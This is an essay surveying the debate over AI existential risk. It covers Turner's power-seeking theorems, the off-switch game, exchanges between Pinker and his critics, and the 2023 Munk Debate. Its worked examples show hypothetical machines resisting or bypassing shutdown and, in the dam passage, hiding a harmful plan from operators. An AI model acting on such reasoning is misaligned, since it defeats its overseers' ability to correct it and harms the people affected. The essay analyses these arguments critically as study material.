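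The same reasoning can favour harmless behaviour. An optimal robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Gaining power also does not always help, and the paper includes an environment in which gaining it is a detour for most reward functions.

The result challenges one part of "Don't Fear the Terminator", in which LeCun and Zador attributed power-seeking to evolution. Here it follows from the layout of the environment, with no assumption about instincts. But the theorems cover only agents that act optimally in environments with a finite number of states, which they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real tasks are seldom like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expected their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents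 which care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower anyone else.

### Turner's reservations and Thorstad's objections

Turner and colleagues published the paper in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Turner later came to object to how people used it. In May 2023 he added a note to his original blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding its actions.

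In the model, the coffee robot compares plans by how much coffee reward they bring. A real robot trained with the same reward might learn only a set of habits, such as walking to the machine and filling a cup, without ever comparing plans. Calculating the best plan then wouldn't tell us what the robot would do about its off switch. LeCun had made a similar point in the thread. In his note, Turner recommends follow-up work that no longer assumes optimal behaviour and treats rewards more realistically.

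The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports a fear of catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

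He makes three objections to the theorems. The first is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. They explain why people could not turn off a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but they do not show that a machine would try. Power in Turner's sense is compatible with any goal, including saving whales.

For the second, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the example with the kitchen and the garden, we could replace the off state with ten states of counting sheep. The highest reward then falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so by Turner's way of counting, most goals now favour going there. This would be an easy way to make machines harmless, unless a clever machine would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another.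 In that case, we can learn little about what it will do from the number of states on each side.

Thorstad's third objection is that the number of value reassignments that lead to bad behavior doesn't show how likely that behavior is. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but nobody concludes that this person was lucky to turn out decent. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reassignments in which the person is a criminal, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime. A machine with some ability to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen conditions, would not have got its values by a random shuffle either.

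This last objection is strong against anyone who reads the theorems as a forecast. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of it by pointing out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But Thorstad's comparison relies on a person who has already learned decent values, and LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether machines will reliably learn them. The theorems cannot settle that disagreement because they do not model training.

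*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a more mixed conclusion, that the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth but probably doesn't let us predict much about an agent whose final goals we do not know. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Similarly, in the coffee model, the same robot leaves the person alone when retaliation is likely and disables the person when it can expect to get away with it.

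### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell told Ford in 2018 that his remedy was a machine that pursues people's objectives without being sure what they are. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that the machine's evidence about those objectives comes from human behaviour.

In 2016, three years before the thread, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out what this would mean for an off switch. Among other arguments, they wanted to examine the view that a machine would resist being switched off only if it were programmed to preserve itself. They cited an article about Facebook's AI expert for that view.

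In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action on a person's behalf, such as booking a holiday. It has three options. It can act at once without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it does not know how much the action is worth to them.

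Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the person allows a good action and switches the robot off before a bad one, so waiting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot gains 0.2 by leaving its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or the robot switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

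The coffee robot has no such reason to wait. In its model, the probability of a switch-off is 0.01 whether or not it is about to do something terrible, so it learns nothing from being switched off. If the person in the off-switch game pressed the switch at random like this, waiting would yield 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, less than the 0.7 the robot would get by bypassing the person. A robot that is uncertain about what people want defers only if it treats the person's decision as evidence. If it cannot learn any more about what they want, it can replace all the possible values with their average, here 0.7, and act as if it were certain.

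To wait, the robot must also trust the person's judgement. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. They then allow a good action with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, so waiting yields 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.57. Acting at once yields 0.7, so the robot bypasses the person. With these values, it waits only if the person errs less than about 18 per cent of the time. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

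| Plan | Robot 90% sure the action is good | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Wait for a person who errs 30% of the time | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is confidently wrong about what people want would ignore an adult in the same way. This is a serious weakness in the remedy, because that is the robot people most need to switch off.

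The calculation above uses a fixed error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

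Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants cannot pick out a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also covers only one decision, and the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

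In *If We Succeed*, Russell listed further problems. People often act against their own preferences, so a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that someone it saw lose at chess had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually influence people to want things that are easier to provide. Even if researchers solved all of this, someone could still build a machine with a fixed objective. Russell was less hopeful about preventing that, given the world's poor record against malicious software.

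## Pinker and his critics, 2016–2022

Russell proposed his uncertain robot to solve a problem that Pinker did not expect competent engineers to have. On Edge.org, Pinker had mainly argued that machines would lack an alpha male's ambitions, and added a few lines on safeguards. He made a fuller case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress with a chapter on existential threats, and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*.

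In the essay, Pinker separates the older fear that computers will enslave us because they want to dominate from the newer fear that they will subjugate us by accident while single-mindedly pursuing a goal we gave them. He considers both groundless. He describes the second fear accurately and traces it to Wiener, though critics often told him he had missed it.

### Gadgets, experiments and tests

According to Pinker, people who fear a takeover picture intelligence as a single substance. They reason that we have more of it than animals and machines will have more of it than us, so machines will treat us as we have treated animals. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the book published in Popular Science, he calls this substance a "wish-granting potion".

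Pinker instead describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, or software modules, each with the knowledge to pursue certain goals in one domain. People can find food, make friends and bring up children. A computer can simulate the climate or sort millions of accounting records, but nobody has programmed it to attract a mate. If human and machine gadgets differ, there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake people.

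He also expected knowledge to come slowly. He compared the machine in horror stories to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. He argued that a real system has to learn about people and objects by dealing with them, and that running its program faster doesn't make events happen faster. It would also need people to build its processors and connect it to machinery. Without them, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". This last point is weak because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to connect software to factories and bank accounts.

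Pinker thought that writers on technological danger underrate laws, norms and institutions. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned Pinker and his fellow graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because he believed its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker replied that freedom of thought has depended very little on technology. Europe burned heretics when people still wrote with quills, and the most technologically advanced countries now score highest for democracy and human rights. This comparison is good evidence about tools that governments use, but weaker evidence about a system that makes its own plans.

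Pinker called stories about AI causing disasters by accident "self-refuting". In one, an AI has to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. In another, an AI turns everything, including us, into paper clips. He objected that these stories depend on designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but hand it control of the universe without testing it, and on a machine that is clever enough to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request.

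Pinker wrote that real engineers develop a technology in small steps, test it, and keep adjusting it for safety. He noted that deaths in industry, the home and transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. These figures are impressive, but they are about safety in general, and governments and engineers achieved much of the decline by studying accidents that had already happened.

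### Torres and the costs of doom stories

Émile P. Torres, a writer on existential risk then writing as Phil Torres, answered Pinker several times. Torres's Salon article *Fear our new robot overlords* quotes the alpha-male passage together with Pinker's definition of intelligence, so readers could see both his reasoning and his conclusion.

The next year, Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, took up Pinker's argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) and used it again in his own magazine. Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that no serious expert feared an evil or alpha-male machine. Torres argued that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from ours could destroy us without hating us, the way builders destroy ant colonies because they are more powerful and want to put houses there.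 Getting our values 90 per cent right might not help, just as dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent like the person you wanted.

Torres's quotation from Pinker, taken from Shermer, is accurate but incomplete. In the same 2015 answer, Pinker also discussed a system that commandeers energy and disregards human safety, the kind of danger Torres wanted him to consider. Torres also calculated that a simulated human brain could earn a PhD in under five minutes. Pinker's argument that knowledge is slow to acquire is a good reply, since many doctorates require experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten.

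Torres's longest reply, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018), reproduces part of the chapter paragraph by paragraph, with comments in between. Much of this part is about the harm that warnings can do. Pinker writes that fear of a mythical "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that the possibility of an Iraqi nuclear bomb served to justify the invasion of 2003. He adds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a list of exotic dangers may distract them from climate change and nuclear war, and that people who think humanity is finished may stop trying to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love.

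Torres answered with examples of warnings that had been right. Chamberlain ceded territory to Hitler despite warnings in the 1930s, and fears about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Both writers picked their examples, so neither list shows how often warnings do more good than harm. Pinker's two cases involve governments exaggerating an enemy's weapons. The ozone case is closer to a scientific warning about AI, but chemists could measure the ozone, and nobody can yet measure a superintelligence. The survey doesn't show whether gloomy forecasts make people selfish or just suit people who already are.

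Some of Torres's complaints about sources are well founded. Pinker quotes Eric Zencey on the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking and calls him an engineer, though he was a political economist. Pinker's source is a magazine article that gave no source for the quotation. Torres wrote to Zencey and, in the second part of the critique, quotes his reply that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context". Zencey did believe in an ecological crisis. Pinker also treats the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 as almost baseless, but the New York Times article he cites describes legitimate concerns as well as exaggeration.

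The critique also accuses Pinker of attacking straw men on machine superintelligence. This is only partly fair, because he did describe value misalignment and give reasons for rejecting it. Torres could more safely have said that he chose the crudest examples of it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) called the critique "crushing". Torres also attacked the book in an article for Salon. The biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) that the errors listed in the article were mainly quotations that allegedly misrepresented the people quoted. He considered the disagreements about AI differences of opinion and found no substantive criticism of the book's data on progress. A misused quotation such as Zencey's is still an error, even if it doesn't affect the data.

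### Aaronson's mammoth

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, admired the book, shared most of Pinker's values and thought other dangers were more urgent than AI. But in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that he did not think the chapter's arguments on AI would survive scrutiny. He summarised them fairly and quoted the most important sentences, but did not mention Pinker's appeal to testing and the culture of safety.

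Aaronson's best objection is that two of Pinker's arguments conflict. Pinker says that intelligence is separate from motivation, but also that an intelligent machine would not pursue an absurd goal such as turning the universe into paper clips. Aaronson asked why, if the two are separate, a machine couldn't devote vast intelligence to a goal that looks insane to us. People have often put great intelligence into base or bizarre projects.

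He also thought it obvious that a general ability to solve problems exists, and that Newton had more of it than most people, who have more of it than a chicken. Newton was probably nowhere near the maximum, because evolution limited his brain in ways that have nothing to do with physics, such as the width of the birth canal.

Pinker argued that the physical world would hold a clever machine back. Aaronson replied with a story about a mammoth that watches the first humans arrive. The mammoth reasons that it is bigger and stronger, and that cleverness is only one factor among many. It is right for a while, because humans need time to turn intelligence into spears. In the long run, things go worse than even the most paranoid mammoth could have imagined, though by Aaronson's own estimate this took between ten thousand and a million years. The story shows that physical limits do not protect the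 less intelligent side for ever, but Pinker was also saying that they give people time to react, and mammoths could not use that time.

Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "Don't build one." Aaronson pointed out that people had built nuclear weapons, for what seemed excellent reasons at the time. He argued that a dangerous AI would be harder to contain because anyone with the code could copy it. He added that if the plan was to build a good AI to stop the bad ones, Pinker largely agreed with the people he was criticising.

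### Pinker and Russell in conversation, 2020

On 15 June 2020 Pinker and Russell discussed these questions for nearly two hours on a podcast, transcribed in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020). Both thought that deep learning would stall without older methods based on symbols and reasoning. Russell pointed out that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one crude drawing, and he gently mocked the hope of surpassing human intelligence by making systems a thousand times larger. Such scaling has since taken AI further than either of them expected. They also agreed that goals and intelligence are separate. Pinker called the orthogonality thesis a fancy name for a distinction that the philosopher David Hume had made in the eighteenth century.

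Pinker then said that takeover stories came in two kinds, one about a will to power and the other about collateral damage. Under the first, he included the argument that any intelligent system must maximise its own survival "at all costs", because it cannot achieve a goal if it does not exist. He had heard people make this argument and thought it fallacious. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony and not itself.

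Neither example refutes the instrumental claim as Bostrom stated it. An iPhone does not compare plans, so it has no plan in which survival would help. The bee fits the claim fairly well, because it gives up its life when that serves its goal, as Bostrom's machine would, but has to survive until it reaches the intruder. Pinker refuted the view that every intelligent system must, by definition, preserve itself. Russell's coffee robot argument requires only the weaker view that staying on usually helps a machine achieve its goal, which Pinker did not refute.

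On collateral damage, Pinker repeated that only an idiot would build a machine with a single goal. He argued that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, and that cars also have brakes, mufflers and catalytic converters. He quoted Russell's remark that engineers just call it building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down. Russell had meant this as a standard that AI researchers should meet, but Pinker used it to describe what they already do.

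Russell accused Pinker of knocking down "one straw man after another". Pinker answered that he had taken one example, a machine that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer, from Russell's own book. Russell said that the number of goals a machine has is irrelevant, because together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether that ranking matches ours. He argued that a designer could write a thousand terms into the objective and still leave out a million. He gave the example of the colour of the sky, which no list of human values mentions because nobody is thinking of changing it, though many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

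Pinker repeatedly objected that the scare stories all give the AI a single goal, and he did not believe that AI researchers needed a warning against such an absurd project. He was right about the stories, but this did not answer Russell's argument about longer lists of goals. Russell invited him to write out the correct objective so that others could look for ways it would fail, but Pinker did not attempt it.

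Pinker proposed testing "the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell doubted that this could work for a machine more capable than people. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications without finding a fault that made some of the answers wrong. To test a superhuman planner, engineers would have to simulate the world and every way the machine might use it. Pinker replied that the same complexity would hamper the machine. If nobody can foresee how billions of people will react, the machine can't either, and its plans will go wrong. This makes stories of a flawless takeover less plausible, but it's less reassuring about machines that make mistakes, since they can do a lot of damage without taking over.

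Pinker and Russell drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thought exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy, while Russell thought the industry had lost public trust by denying the risks until Chernobyl. Pinker also objected to multiplying a tiny probability by the enormous value of humanity's future, since by that reasoning people should also worry about toxic killer gerbils nibbling everyone to death. Russell asked whether Pinker would still laugh if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them.

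Pinker conceded that a powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, and that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell conceded that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because early warnings would probably lead people to fix the problem or restrict the research. He expected superintelligence by the end of the century, later than most experts did, and admitted that his own remedy might fail. Their forecasts were therefore not far apart, but they disagreed about whether anyone had to work on the problem for things to turn out well.

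### Would it understand what we meant?

During the conversation, Russell complained that Pinker used "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. He was referring to the argument that a truly clever machine would never misread a simple order. If that argument is correct, most of the accident stories no longer hold. Muehlhauser had mentioned this objection in 2014 and left the answer to Bostrom, and Mitchell made a related argument in the Munk Debate of 2023.

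One of Pinker's two reasons is that the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence. That is true, but understanding an intention is different from wanting to fulfil it. A confidence trickster has to know exactly what a widow wants to do with her savings, but he doesn't use that knowledge to help her. Pinker had drawn this distinction himself when he wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom had applied it to machines in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that an AI with the final goal of making us happy might realise that its programmers did not mean for it to put electrodes in our brains, but that its goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant.

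Suppose the machine controlling Pinker's dam is scored only on how steady it keeps the water level. To use invented numbers, flooding the town scores 0.99 and releasing the water slowly scores 0.95. The machine understands that its operators want the town to survive, but this changes neither score, so it floods the town. If its score depended on doing what the operators meant, the same understanding would lead it to release the water slowly.

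Understanding the operators can also help the first machine carry out its plan. If it calculates a one-in-five chance that they will discover the plan and stop it, flooding scores only 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, and the slow release is better. But if it understands them well enough to hide the plan, flooding is best again.

Pinker also argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is itself intelligence. But a machine can balance only the goals it has. Protecting the town was never one of them, so the machine has no conflict to resolve.

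The argument works against stories in which a machine tries to carry out our wishes but takes them too literally, like a genie. Such a machine will make fewer mistakes as its understanding improves, and people who give language models vague requests now usually get roughly what they meant. The remaining problem is to make a machine whose goal is to carry out our wishes. Russell's uncertain robot was an attempt to build one, so Pinker was assuming a solution to the problem Russell was working on.

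### Is "superintelligence" a coherent idea?

In June 2022 Pinker and Aaronson debated whether larger versions of language models such as GPT-3 would lead to general intelligence. Aaronson, who was about to spend a year on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3, published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker admitted that such models had refuted his intuitions about what a neural network could do, but he thought GPT-3 was only good at extending text. People now use its successors to answer email and write articles and legal briefs, but Pinker said at the time that nobody used GPT-3 for these tasks except to show off.

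Pinker's main objection was to the goal of building a general intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, a basketball tactic that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected "just better and better gadgets", with no general intelligence and no existential threat.

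Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence, but he offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a kind of computation, as he and Pinker both believed, such a machine is possible in principle. Aaronson also imagined sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, and asked whether ordinary people would have much left to do except understand and carry out the machines' ideas.

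Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity, and a machine that gave the same advice in seconds would be no wiser. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold increase in speed covers only about ten more choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson answered in the comments that Pinker had switched examples. Aaronson's example was a sped-up simulation of Einstein, which would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possibilities.

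Pinker's argument about experiments was stronger. Faster thinking does not speed up clinical trials or particle accelerators, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. How much this matters depends on the subject. If a medical discovery takes one year of thinking and nine years of trials, thinking a thousand times faster reduces the total from ten years to just over nine. If the thinking takes nine years and the trials one, the total falls to about one year. Mathematics needs no trials, and Aaronson expected people to learn by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original proofs.

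Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate in July. The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker accepts *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. She asked why it should not extend beyond the human range. In Pinker's reply, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he compared *g* to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also be better fencers on average, he argued, but the score does not explain how bodies work, and nobody can build a superathlete by extrapolating it. He added that computers had been far better than people at some parts of IQ tests since the 1970s, but this had not helped them to drive cars or cure cancer. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* contains an email exchange in which Hanania also raised *g* with Pinker, following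 Hanania's article on the diminishing returns to intelligence.

Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, writing that anyone can define them and would recognise them, but that this does not make them coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson countered that an idea is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. By that standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, whereas a square circle is incoherent. He argued that if Pinker now accepted that people would recognise a superintelligence, they no longer disagreed about the concept, only about whether anyone could build one. Pinker replied that he had instead meant that the word "superintelligence" corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world.

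Pinker argued that driving has a simple goal and needs only three kinds of control, yet after huge investment it still seemed years or decades away from automation. He added that people in the 1960s had expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which nobody has built because they would be very hard to make and not much use. Aaronson thought driverless cars were already close to human safety and that Pinker's doubts were really about timing. He argued that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one machine that plays music, sends letters and does sums. The sceptic would have been right that such a machine was hard to build, but people eventually built it.

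Even if Pinker was right that there is no single scale of intelligence, much of the danger could remain. Russell told him in 2020 that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of short-term memory, yet people still have power over chimpanzees. To take control from people, a machine would need to be better than them at only a few things, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and each of those could be a gadget in Pinker's sense.

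## The Munk Debate and the split among deep learning's founders, 2023

In the summer of 2022, the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, were not publicly disagreeing about the danger of AI. A year later, Bengio and Hinton were warning that AI could lead to human extinction, and LeCun debated Bengio in Toronto, arguing that it would not.

### How Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

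In January 2016 Bengio had sounded like a sceptic. When Will Knight of MIT Technology Review asked him whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing, he replied that some were "grossly overestimating" its progress. Malik (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, welcomed the interview as "much needed sanity" after the warnings from Hawking and Musk. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a post on LessWrong, placed Bengio beside Ng and LeCun among the researchers who publicly doubted that AI would soon threaten humanity. It also noted that Ng thought it useless to look more than five years ahead, while LeCun and Bengio approved of people thinking about long-term safety. In the comments, a doctoral student from Bengio's laboratory reported several conversations with him on the subject and wrote that he "has moved on this issue". By the Facebook thread of 2019, Bengio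 held a position between the two sides.

Bengio gave his reasons for moving further in an interview with Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator of the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 could do things he had not expected so soon, and OpenAI had built them without new scientific ideas, using only more computing power and more data. He thought these systems resembled human intuition. They gave quick answers that were usually good but sometimes completely wrong, because they lacked the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call System 2. Many researchers were trying to add this kind of reasoning, and Bengio thought they might need a few years or several decades.

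Either estimate worried him because societies react slowly, and he pointed to governments' decades of doing little about climate change. He also thought AI differed from every earlier technology, because those could not think for themselves and so were subservient to people by construction. He felt he should have paid more attention to the link between intelligence and power, and said he had thought it through only in the previous few months.

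Bengio already knew the argument about instrumental goals and had summarised Russell's version of it fairly in 2019, but his estimate of when it might matter had changed. By the following year he was speaking more sharply, saying in *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* that building machines that are superior to us and attached to their own aims was "playing dice with humanity's future", and that governments should criminalise it, as they have human cloning.

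Hinton changed his mind in the same months. He left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. One of his arguments, which Bengio repeated to Griffiths, is that digital machines can pass what they learn directly to one another. Someone who has learned French cannot copy the knowledge into another person's head, but a thousand copies of one neural network can each read different books and then exchange the changes in their connections, so every copy gains what all of them have learned.

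LeCun, an old friend of Hinton's who had worked with him in Toronto in the 1980s, told Griffiths that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany". According to LeCun, Hinton had expected human-level AI in 50 or 100 years and now expected it in perhaps 20, so he had begun to think about consequences he had not worried about before. LeCun said that he and others had long been thinking about them and had reached a different conclusion.

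Two public statements made the split visible. In March 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, and more than 1,000 scientists supported it, according to Munk Debates' notice for the Toronto event, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On 30 May hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

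By then, the three disagreed more about how dangerous smarter-than-human machines would be than about when they would arrive. Bengio told Griffiths that LeCun, too, thought such machines could arrive within a few years, and Tegmark had the impression that LeCun had shortened his estimates. In 2017 LeCun had told a newspaper that human-level AI was decades away, so anyone who agreed with him could put off the question of danger. In 2023 he could no longer rely on that timeline and had to argue that people would be able to control such machines.

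### Mitchell against Russell, 2019 and 2021

Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the debate, still thought such machines were a long way off, and she doubted the danger for a different reason. In October 2019, a few weeks after the Facebook thread, she responded to Russell in the New York Times. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that controls the climate. When its operators ask it to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, it decides to do so by getting rid of people.

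Mitchell objected that this machine combines abilities that may not go together. It surpasses people in general intelligence and has the speed and precision of a computer, yet it lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted what it is doing. She argued that human intelligence forms one system with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that nobody knows whether engineers could separate it from the rest and give it any goal they chose. She thought such speculation could not guide policy until scientists understood intelligence better.

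This argument challenges the orthogonality thesis, but it also weakens her own side's case. Pinker and LeCun believe that intelligence and goals are separate, so they expect engineers can leave out the wish to rule. If Mitchell is right that the two cannot be separated, LeCun's brilliant but obedient machine may be as impossible as Russell's climate system. Her evidence is also thin, because the close connection between intelligence and desires in humans is a single example and cannot show that the two must be connected in every mind.

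Russell and Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021, according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Russell argued that the attempt to build true AI is among the gravest existential risks people face. According to the summary in Complexity Digest's *Be it resolved* (2021), Mitchell argued that AI is nowhere close to the human talent for understanding and generalising, and may never come close, and that unfounded fears of superintelligence hinder research into human intelligence.

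### Four interviews before the debate

Griffiths interviewed the four speakers separately before the June 2023 debate, so each could argue at length without rebuttal.

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, since nobody had invented the technology yet in either case. He thought engineers would have to build human-level AI deliberately, and did not expect it to emerge by surprise. They would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step.

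LeCun said that people would not build such machines if they could not make them safe. His example was nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and gave up as too dangerous. But giving up nuclear cars did little harm, since drivers already had petrol. A company or an army that gives up a more capable AI may lose to a rival that keeps developing it.

LeCun also repeated the biological argument from his 2019 essay, including the claim that orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". He concluded that we would build machines "to be subservient to us", with no wish to dominate.

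Bengio argued that a machine could harm people without such a wish. Griffiths asked him why a machine would harm us when it cannot take offence at how someone looked at it across a bar. Bengio answered with the instrumental claim that for almost any goal "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation". To preserve itself, a machine may need to control its surroundings, including people, and may find it useful to please or fool them. He added that research in economics and reinforcement learning suggests it is very hard to ask a machine for exactly what we intend. A small mismatch could grow, and the machine might do something terrible for us without recognizing it as such.

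LeCun rejected the dominance claim and Bengio asserted the instrumental one, so they did not contradict each other on this point. They had likewise addressed different claims four years earlier. LeCun told Griffiths that he disagreed with Hinton about whether an intelligent system would necessarily dominate, but Bengio's argument does not require dominance to be inevitable. It requires only that machines pursue goals over time and that designers sometimes get the goals wrong.

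Mitchell described the AI systems of 2023 as tools with no agency of their own and said, "They don't want anything." She argued that because they had learned passively from text, they had missed what babies learn by acting on the world. She thought people were prone to see minds in machines that talk, and that newspapers made this worse, for instance with an inaccurate story about GPT-4 hiring a worker. She said companies also benefited from this impression, because calling a product powerful enough to destroy humanity is "great marketing."

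Mitchell's description of the chatbots was reasonable, and Bengio agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. But the motion was about AI research and development, and therefore about the systems this research would produce. About those, Mitchell said only that she could not tell what AI would be like in 500 years and saw no evidence that it would become autonomous enough to replace people in the near future. She considered misuse by bad actors the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she did not believe it would lead to one. As a specialist in complex systems, she thought that society's many institutions and technologies protect it from any single shock.

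Tegmark was alarmed mostly by how people had behaved. For years, he said, thinkers had advised against connecting powerful AI systems to the internet, teaching them to write code or showing them how to manipulate people, and companies had since done all three. He called it "complete nonsense" to say these were early days, because many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one. Those dates have passed, and no machine yet does everything better than people.

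### On stage in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, the four speakers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Video Highlight's notes on the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, cover the opening statements, rebuttals, discussion and closing statements.

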